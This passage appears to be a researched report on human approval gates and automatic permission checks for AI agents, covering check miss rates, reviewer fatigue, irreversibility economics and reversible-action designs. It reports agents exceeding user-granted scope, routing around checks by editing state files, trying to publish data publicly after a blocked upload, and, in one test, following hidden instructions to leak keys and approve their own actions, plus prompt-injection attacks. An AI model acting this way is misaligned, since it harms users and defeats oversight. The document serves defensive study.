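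Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get something harmful through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping past the check, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.83³ = 43%. Real attempts are less independent, since a check that blocks one deletion will probably block a similar one. But the added risk is why the software needs limits on repeated refusals. When the agent reaches a limit, the software brings in a person, or ends the run if there is no screen where anyone could answer.

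The check can also catch a bad workaround after a first attempt fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

### Why it mistakes weak evidence for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly detected the danger, such as an agent being about to overwrite the code's shared history. It then found something in the conversation that resembled permission and allowed the action without verifying that the permission covered it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the check treated this as consent to the overwrite. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

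The mistake is hard to fix because people give permission in vague terms. A developer who says "clean up the PR" expects the agent to do a dozen things without asking about each one. A check that required explicit permission for each one would block ordinary work again. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the check for this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits weren't, such as which files to clean up or whose jobs to cancel. The agents made 253 changes in response. Of the changes that went beyond what the researchers' answer key allowed, 81% went through, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test.

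Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the check. More than a third of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which skip the check by design. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often edited a file that recorded the state of the system, which had the same effect. In clean-up tasks, where this happened most, 92.9% of the harmful changes went through. Among the 160 changes that did reach the check, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

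The rest of the difference comes from the requests. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where the conversation usually held some evidence of what the user wanted, but Ji and colleagues deliberately removed that evidence. They say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, which seems right.

#### Stating the limits

A November 2026 test explains the misses better. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Their checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of permitted ones. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

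The reason was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test results for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own results, but the user hadn't said so, and the check approved the deletion of a colleague's results.

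Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. Misses on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and wrong refusals fell to 2–3%. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Stronger checking models helped much less than the extra sentence. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's checking model, it refused to answer every time it reached the reasoning step. Claude Code treats no answer as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

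Even with clear limits, checks missed some forbidden actions. A command to cancel job 48213 doesn't show whose job it is, and a check without access to the agent's earlier search can't determine the owner. In tests with a common checking procedure, the miss rate for forbidden job cancellations was 60% with the limits stated but fell to 4% when the check could also read the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic withholds those results from its own check because they could contain hidden instructions. Yang and colleagues didn't test the procedure with hostile text in its input, so the miss rate may be higher than 4% under attack.

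Codex rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with clear limits, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those cases, its stated reasons included that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope, none of which makes a forbidden action authorized.

The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A developer writing their own will sometimes forget a limit. But such a sentence takes little effort to write. For the data agent, it could be "Delete only duplicates created by Tuesday's import, and only if they have no orders."

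Here are the miss rates for Claude Code's check in the tests so far:

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | Sending private data outside the company | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, real overreach | Going beyond what the user allowed | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Breaking limits the user hadn't made clear | 81%, or 70% of those the check saw |
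| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Mostly breaking unstated limits | 42–67% in three runs |
| Yang and colleagues, limits added | The same actions | 8% |

The check catches most actions that would be dangerous in any project, but it does badly when an action is wrong only because of something the user knows and hasn't said. This pattern is fairly clear, even though the versions of the check differ and Yang and colleagues had only 24 harmful actions from Claude Code.

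### Deliberate attacks

Attackers look for the cases that a check gets wrong, so its miss rate on ordinary actions is a poor guide to how many attacks it will miss. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of all Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just memorization.

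Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 ways of hiding hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. The check can explain little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts bypassed and no check. Checking made a larger difference in Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate of attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed to get past the check might succeed more often.

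Commenting on these results, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an attack that any automatic check might miss. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before it runs the tests, but the helper is malicious and sends the user's data to the attacker. The command looks like normal setup, so a human reviewer would probably approve it too. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

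### Harm in real sessions

Test results can't show how much harm reaches users, so Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

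These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Anthropic doesn't give those rates, but suppose the system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The advantage of auto mode disappears once its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if blocked attempts trigger flags, because they would add many harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group.

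The users also differ. They chose their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives them more chances to go wrong and would make auto mode look worse. The result is consistent with the experiment on paid testers, but it's weak evidence on its own.

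### Should a person back up the check?

One compromise is to have a model screen the actions and a person decide on the ones it flags. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people who had no software background. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

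People who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and flagged the other 10 for the person to review. Those 10 included all 7 cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. Refusing everything the model flagged would have stopped all of it, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the task needed.

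Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some probably liked the idea once they saw it. A user can grant extra permission when the assistant asks, which no automatic check can do for them. It's harder to explain why more than a third of the participants who saw a request to permanently delete an old timesheet allowed it.

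A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Yan can't say why they were more lenient than the other groups. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't make people stricter about the remaining ones.

The main argument for screening is reviewer fatigue of the kind Turan simulated, and a day of 18 actions is too short to test it. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much screening could help. Suppose a tired reviewer who answers every request catches only 5% of harmful actions. If a model passed on only a few actions, including 90% of the harmful ones, the reviewer might still catch 17% of the harmful actions they saw. The combined catch rate would be 0.9 × 0.17 = 15%, three times as high, but still far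 below the 90% the company would get by refusing every flagged action.

So the retailer should use a person to supply information the model lacks, rather than merely to confirm its warnings. When the agent is about to delete a colleague's test results, only the user can answer "Did you mean only your own?", and that question is harder to answer by reflex than "Approve?". Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the limits are uncertain, though they didn't measure how often an agent would have to ask.

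### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight is hard for reasons beyond the fatigue of repeated approvals. A person supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of plans and tool calls, and judge each request as an expert would. Few people can do this for long, so they fall back on shortcuts. For example, the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* used shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

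According to Mitchell and colleagues, the damage then builds up, because people who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it and so become worse at judging the machine's work. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which an operator becomes less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system takes over more of the work.

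They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals rewards agents for smooth summaries and easily skimmed plans, which makes reviewers even less attentive. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have counted as acceptable if a developer had used the testers' answers this way.

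One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorize as they happen. They partly agree with a second objection, that better displays would solve the problem, but point out that a display can't give a reviewer time, rest or expertise.

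This is a position paper, and some steps in its argument have stronger evidence than others. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the claim that attention fades within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other work, such as studies of essay writing and colonoscopy, and nobody seems to have followed people who approve agents' actions for months. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Supervision can also help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 web tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative designs when supervising an agent, but they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

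Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as airport security does with artificial threats in X-ray images. This would suit the retailer, because real harmful refunds are too rare to measure a manager's catch rate, but one planted refund a day would give a usable estimate within a few months. The software would have to block payment of the planted refunds. Managers should know that the test exists, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

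### When every step looks harmless

Approvals can also fail because no single action is wrong. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed.

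The researchers found the mistake only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer. An approval gate wouldn't have helped, since the agent was only reading data, doing arithmetic and writing a results file. The laboratory also worried about a subtler fault. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, even though the program runs without an error and the graph looks fine.

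Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and can intervene in time. An approval button lets them intervene in time and gives them some control. Knowing what the system can do and seeing what it is doing take far more effort. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

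Scientists at the laboratory also argued about how much to tell an agent in advance. With sparse instructions, the agent had to guess at the method. Very detailed instructions meant the scientists had done much of the thinking themselves, and in one small experiment the agent also used more tokens. The advice to state limits clearly doesn't require that much detail. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added named only what the agent was allowed to touch, which is much quicker to write down than a scientific method.

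The fieldwork covers one laboratory's tests, not live approvals, so it can't show how common such errors are. It also isn't independent support for Mitchell and colleagues, because Passi is an author of both works and of the interview study with developers.

### Is it better to review actions one at a time or in batches?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. They don't report testing it, and no published experiment seems to compare the catch rates of blocking approvals and batch review. Yan's study comes closest, but people in all three of its groups answered one prompt at a time.

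The indirect evidence is mixed. Batches interrupt reviewers less often, and seeing related actions together can reveal a problem that no single action shows, as with the raw invoice rows in report.csv. But one bad action is easier to miss in a batch, especially with an "approve all" button. The higher refusal rate for plans doesn't settle the question, because people refuse plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

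A company could test the effect of batching with a simple experiment. Two groups would review the same set of actions, with one dangerous action hidden among them. One group would see the actions one at a time and the other would see them in batches. With about 530 people in each group, roughly the size of Anthropic's study, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 20%. The company should also count the harmless actions each group refuses.

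## How irreversibility decides which actions must wait

Reviewers miss many harmful actions, so the retailer should have them focus on actions where a refusal would prevent the most lasting damage. Economists developed a way to identify such cases in the 1970s, during debates about forests and factories.

### The value of waiting

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners could wait and still build the road later, but they couldn't get the forests back after building it. They didn't know how much people would value the forests in the future. Henry proved that a planner who replaces such an unknown value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. The average leaves out the chance to choose again after learning more. Arrow and Fisher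 (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar argument about developing land.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In an example with invented figures, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year, the price is equally likely to be $150 or $50, and it then stays there permanently. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300.

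A company that waits a year will know the price. It will build if the price is $150, gaining $850, and won't build if the price is $50, avoiding a $250 loss. The average gain is $425, which is worth about $386 today. Building now is already profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the forest and factory theories measure the same thing. Leaving aside the direct cost of the delay, it is

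value of waiting = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

where E is the average over the possible futures. A decision maker who chooses after the news arrives gets the left-hand term, and one who chooses now gets the right-hand term. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting. The OECD lists the same three conditions in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

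The version closest to approvals comes from Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. An investor should commit only if

cost of delay > chance that the commitment proves a mistake × size of the mistake

For the factory, the right-hand side is 50% × $250 = $125 next year, which is worth $114 today. A year's delay costs only about $27, so the company should wait.

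Under Bernanke's rule, only possible bad news affects the decision to wait. If the good price were $500 instead of $150, the company should still wait, because the chance and size of the mistake would be the same. An investor can therefore be right to postpone a project with a huge expected return and immediately start one with a small expected return. Likewise, an action's usefulness isn't a reason for the retailer to skip the review.

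### When to hold an action

The new information in an approval is the reviewer's judgement, and waiting alone doesn't produce it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information comes with time whatever the decision maker does. But a deletion request can sit in a queue for a week without anyone learning anything about it. A manager has to spend time reviewing it, and an inattentive manager gives the retailer very little information.

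This is where the catch rate comes in. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, c the catch rate and L the irreversible loss. If the action runs at once, the expected loss is pL. If the software holds it, the harm still happens whenever the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss is p(1 − c)L. Holding saves the difference, and the retailer should hold the action when

p × c × L > cost of waiting + cost of reviewing

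The costs on the right include good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. L covers the damage that can't be undone once someone notices the error, plus the cost of repairing the rest.

Suppose the data agent asks to delete a whole customer table. The deletion has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong deletion would cost $500,000. If the reviewer catches mistakes at the 13.6% rate that Anthropic's paid testers achieved, holding the deletion for review saves 0.5% × 13.6% × $500,000 = $340 on average. Waiting and reviewing cost $20, so the deletion should wait. All the figures used here except the 13.6% are invented.

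A $15 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 2% × 13.6% × $15 = $0.04. A two-minute review by a manager costs $1, so the software should pay the refund immediately.

| Catch rate | Saved by holding the deletion (cost $20) | Saved by holding a $400 refund (cost $1) | Saved by holding a $15 refund (cost $1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125 | $0.40 | $0.02 |
| 13.6% | $340 | $1.09 | $0.04 |
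| 45% | $1,125 | $3.60 | $0.14 |
| 100% | $2,500 | $8.00 | $0.30 |

The deletion is worth holding even if the reviewer catches only one wrong deletion in a hundred. Even a perfect reviewer wouldn't justify holding the small refund. The $400 refund is worth holding only if the manager catches at least one wrong refund in eight. For a refund at the retailer's $200 threshold, the manager would have to catch at least one in four. If managers catch fewer than that, the retailer should raise the threshold or give them better information.

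The calculation changes if an automatic check comes first. Suppose the check blocks 89% of wrong deletions and a manager catches 5% of the ones it misses, as in Anthropic's test. The manager's review then saves 0.5% × 11% × 5% × $500,000 = $13.75, which is less than the $20 it costs. This small saving doesn't justify letting the deletion run without review, because the deletion still carries an expected loss of $275. The retailer needs a reviewer with information the check lacks, or a way to reverse the deletion.

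Nobody knows p or L precisely. If the 0.5% were really 0.05%, holding the deletion (with no automatic check) would still save $34, but even a small error would change the decision on the $400 refund. The rule also uses averages, which give too little weight to a loss that would bankrupt the company.

### Whether the agent should wait too

A wrongly deleted customer table is just as lost whether the agent answered tickets or sat idle while waiting for approval. Irreversibility therefore determines whether an action must wait, but the retailer has to decide on other grounds whether the agent should keep working in the meantime.

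One factor is how much of the later work depends on the approval decision. If most of it does, continuing risks the kind of rework described earlier for refused requests, but if little of it does, stopping the agent only wastes time.

Whether an agent should wait for approval also depends on how quickly its request goes stale. If the agent keeps editing the customer table while a manager reviews its request, it changes the records the manager is judging, so it should stop. An agent that has asked to buy stock at a price that expires in ten minutes should also stay available, because it may need to get a new quote and ask again. But if customers and colleagues are changing the records, pausing the agent doesn't help, and the software has to recheck the request before acting on it.

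Applied to the running example, this gives:

| Action | What nobody can undo | Does the action wait? | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently deleting 3,000 apparent duplicates | Lost order histories | Yes | Yes, the rest of the clean-up depends on it |
| Refunding $400 | The money, if the customer keeps it | Yes, if the manager catches at least one wrong refund in eight | No, other tickets don't depend on it |
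| Refunding $15 | At most $15 | No | No |
| Releasing a new delivery-cost calculation to the live shop | Sales lost to wrong prices | Yes | No, it can build the checkout page on a private copy |
| Emailing one customer a routine answer | What the customer has read | No, a mistake costs an apology | No |
| Taking down a page that exposes home addresses | Very little, since the page can go back up | No, the delay does the harm | No |

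These answers depend on the retailer's circumstances. If the retailer sold only a few items a day, a wrong delivery price might cost less than the review. If the routine email were going to 40,000 customers at once, it should wait for approval.

### What counts as undoing an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how the agent's owner could recover from them.

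| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider saw change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
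| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act without authorization |

The retailer can use these classes to estimate the irreversible loss, but shouldn't rely on them alone to decide which actions must wait. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for an outsider in R4, so under their default policy the support agent could never send a routine answer by itself. They acknowledge that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of how serious the harm would be.

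An action can be reversed exactly only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Software often offers an "undo" command that meets only some of these conditions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a developer who reverts a file after its contents have gone out in a public release. The revert restores the file but doesn't withdraw the release.

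#### The same command can be harmless or final

The same command can delete a temporary file or the only copy of the customer database, depending on the name it is given. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the surrounding software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

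They also tried the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code. It normally worked, but if the agent had committed halfway through merging two versions, the undo lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

A label attached to each tool is therefore only a starting point. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools with AI help and compared 481 of them with hints from the tools' developers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The labels and hints disagreed on 118 tools. The labels aren't a reliable standard either. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the labels and 67 were higher than the labels. Their software can classify the same tool differently depending on its exact parameters, and it treats unrecognized tools as irreversible.

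#### Magentic-UI's three labels

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler scheme, used in a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. The developer labels each type of action as "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible. Uploading a file is labeled "always", so the user has to approve it, while scrolling down a page is labeled "never" and runs immediately. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe" because it might open a menu or buy a pizza.

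For a "maybe" action, a language model reads the proposed action and the history of the task, then decides whether to ask the user. It is instructed to consider whether the action is hard to undo, affects other people or exposes private data, and to ask if it is unsure.

Twelve people tried the prototype on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to put items in the shopping cart. Under the hold-or-act rule, the agent can do this without waiting, because the user can empty the cart without losing anything. Participants wanted to approve payments, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary.

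The researchers also ran 24 attack scenarios, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers switched off the protections and ran the prototype on GPT-4o, it followed hidden instructions to leak private login keys, log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval gate therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

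The attack tests are weak evidence that the three labels work. The default settings also confined the agent to a sandbox and gave it a fresh browser with no saved logins, so the labels may have contributed little. The attacks succeeded in none of the 24 scenarios, but that result is also consistent with a true success rate of about 12%. Mozannar and colleagues didn't report how often the model judged "maybe" actions correctly, which is what a retailer would most need to know. They ran their tests in spring 2025, and newer models may judge better.

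### When the delay can't be undone

The forest planners could wait without losing the forest, but waiting during an outage causes losses. Suppose the shop's checkout breaks and the retailer loses $300 in sales every minute. The coding agent proposes restoring the previous version of the software, which has a 5% chance of being the wrong fix and doing $20,000 of lasting damage. With a catch rate of 13.6%, holding the action saves an average of 5% × 13.6% × $20,000 = $136. A 15-minute wait loses $4,500 in sales, so the agent should act without waiting.

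An exception for emergencies is easy to misuse, because an agent may mistake a situation for an emergency and an attacker may fake one. The retailer should measure the harm from delay independently, for example with a monitor that counts failed checkouts, instead of relying on the agent's account. Any emergency action the retailer approves in advance should also be easy to reverse. It could let the agent put back the previous version of the software, but not restore yesterday's copy of the database, because that would erase today's orders.

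Often a smaller action stops the harm and leaves the irreversible choice for later. If a retailer's agent finds customers' addresses on a public page, it can hide the page at once, and a manager can decide in the morning whether to delete it. Hiding the page also preserves the evidence the retailer needs to find out how the addresses got there.

### When harmless steps add up

In the invoice example that Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers, the agent could have undone every step except the last, which was sending report.csv to the auditor. Anyone could have deleted the file before it was sent, but afterwards there was no way to undo the disclosure of the raw invoice rows in it. The approval gate therefore has to come just before the send, and it has to take the earlier steps into account.

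Waghmare and Sufi tested software that treats every action that could send data out as irreversible once an agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded sessions to see where the software would have required approval. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A rule requiring approval for every change but no reads would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless sessions, their software would have produced only nine more prompts than that rule.

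All 11 additional catches came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. The approved list is also a weakness. The auditor was an approved recipient, and if the list included the auditor, this software would have let the raw invoices through.

#### Consequence-oriented approval

Hossain and colleagues designed their Cumulative Consent Ledger for this kind of case. A recorder outside the agent's control logs each tool call and its effects. When the agent writes a new file, the software assumes that the file may contain anything the agent used to make it:

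ancestry of new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ … ∪ ancestry of input k

The file report.csv inherits the origin "raw invoice rows", whatever the agent calls it. Before the agent sends the file, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original instruction to send only summary totals. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

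The reviewer's screen follows four principles:

- Quote the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the recorder, not the agent's description of them.
- State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place.
- Link each claim to the logged events behind it, and show any gaps.

The screen describes the effect but leaves the reviewer to decide whether it breaks the restriction. This screen had the fewest harmful approvals in the volunteer study.

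Without any reviewer, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases. Hossain and colleagues then set it to block violations and unknowns automatically while two small open models worked under attack.

| | Harmful actions carried out, no blocking | Harmful actions carried out, with blocking | Harmless tasks completed, no blocking | Harmless tasks completed, with blocking |
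|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The full monitor caught 86% of the violations that depended on several steps, but only 20% without its memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction, it caught 37.5% and false alarms tripled. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that permission checks fail mostly because they are not given the limits.

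These results probably overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers wrote the scenarios and the recorder captured everything. When they removed part of the record, the monitor caught only 64% of the multi-step violations. Blocking every "unknown" also cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. The researchers suggest sending the unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing. A manager would be well suited to reviewing them, since they may be able to find out where a file came from.

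### Making actions reversible instead

The retailer can also reduce the irreversible loss an action could cause, so that fewer actions need to wait. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *GoEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command, so an agent could act first and let the user check afterwards, provided the user could undo the action or the software limited the possible damage. They accepted that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

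GoEX could undo a database change in two ways. With reversal, a language model writes a command that undoes the change, and the software tests both the original command and the undo command on a small mock-up of the database. With versioning, the database keeps the change provisional until the user confirms or cancels it. Versioning guarantees a correct undo but slows the database down and can make other users wait. Reversal avoids the wait but relies on the model to write the right command.

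When GoEX couldn't undo an action, it restricted what the agent could access. An agent asked to send a Slack message received the user's Slack login but not their bank login. The retailer could similarly cap the support agent's refunds at $500 a day, which would limit the loss even if every refund were wrong.

#### Soft deletion and delayed sending

With soft deletion, the software hides a record but keeps it for a while. Suppose it keeps the customer table for 30 days, staff notice 98% of wrong deletions within that time, and restoring the table costs $2,000. The irreversible loss falls from $500,000 to

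2% × $500,000 + 98% × $2,000 ≈ $12,000

Holding the deletion now saves about $8 (0.5% × 13.6% × $12,000), less than the $20 the hold costs, so the agent can delete the table without asking.

Soft deletion also reveals problems that no manager could have seen when reviewing the original request. Customers who can't log in will complain, and staff will look for orders that have disappeared. The economists' forest planners couldn't test a decision this way, because they couldn't remove a forest for a month and then restore it.

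The final purge after 30 days is still irreversible, so the retailer should put a check just before it, when it has a month of evidence, and pause the purge if anyone has tried to use the records.

Delayed sending works the same way for emails. The software holds each message for ten minutes, during which anyone can cancel it. But as Fisher's formula implies, the delay helps only if someone or something might catch the mistake in that time. For example, the agent might detect on its next ticket that it has confused two customers, or a supervisor might be watching the outbox.

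#### Staging

Staging keeps the effects of a whole task provisional until the end. In *Cordon* (2026), changes inside the system stay reversible and effects on the outside world wait until the software has validated the whole task, when it either releases or cancels everything. Similarly, in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task becomes final only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the software rolls back or compensates for what the agent has done. Staging suits tasks whose steps look harmless individually, because the check covers them together.

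*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently according to how reversible they are. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The software makes the three bookings immediately because it can cancel them, although the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued, so the agent can carry on. If the flight falls through, the software cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. It also cancels the task if something the agent relied on has since changed.

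In a test with 500 emails that should have been sent and 500 that shouldn't, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the others. Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random in simulated retail tasks. At the highest failure rate, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind, compared with 0–7% for six other methods. Restoring a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but it can't undo a sent email.

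Atomix depends on developers labeling actions correctly. If a developer wrongly marks a bank transfer as reversible, the software sends it immediately. Atomix also doesn't check whether an email should be sent, but it has a place to attach such a check, which could be a manager's approval.

#### Rollback

Rollback restores a copy saved before the action. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving one before every destructive action, in case a harmful action gets past the other checks. The copy covers only the company's own systems, so *Parallax* still calls for human approval before irreversible actions that affect the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an agent knows, which its software can always roll back by removing the later part of the conversation, from what the agent has changed in the world.

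The paper also scores whole tasks from 0 to 1 for reversibility, based on the tools involved, before the agent starts. The retailer could use such a score to decide which tasks to leave running overnight. But Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that a score based on tools alone will sometimes be wrong, because the same tool's effects can be reversible in some cases but not others.

Rolling back an agent's action can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then edited a different paragraph themselves and restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit as well as the agent's in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the saved copy with the current file and reversed only the agent's change, which preserved the later edit every time. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person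 to resolve.

The retailer faces the same problem if it discovers a week later that a deletion was wrong. Restoring the whole database would lose a week of orders, so the data agent should save the 3,000 records separately before deleting them. The retailer can then check whether any of the customers have opened new accounts since the deletion before restoring only those records.

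## Why people and teams switch approvals off

An approval gate protects the customer table only while people keep it switched on and read what it shows them. They have little reason to do either, because every approval immediately delays whoever is trying to finish a task, while the harm the gate prevents is rare, comes later and often affects somebody else.

### The incentive to skip a gate

For the retailer, holding the deletion of the customer table saved $340 on average and cost $20. The engineer who runs the data agent faces a different calculation. She gains by skipping the gate when

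w > p × c × L × s × d

where w is what the wait and the review cost her. As before, p is the chance that the action is wrong, c the catch rate and L the irreversible loss. The share of the loss that would fall on her is s, and d is a number between 0 and 1 for how heavily a later loss weighs with her today.

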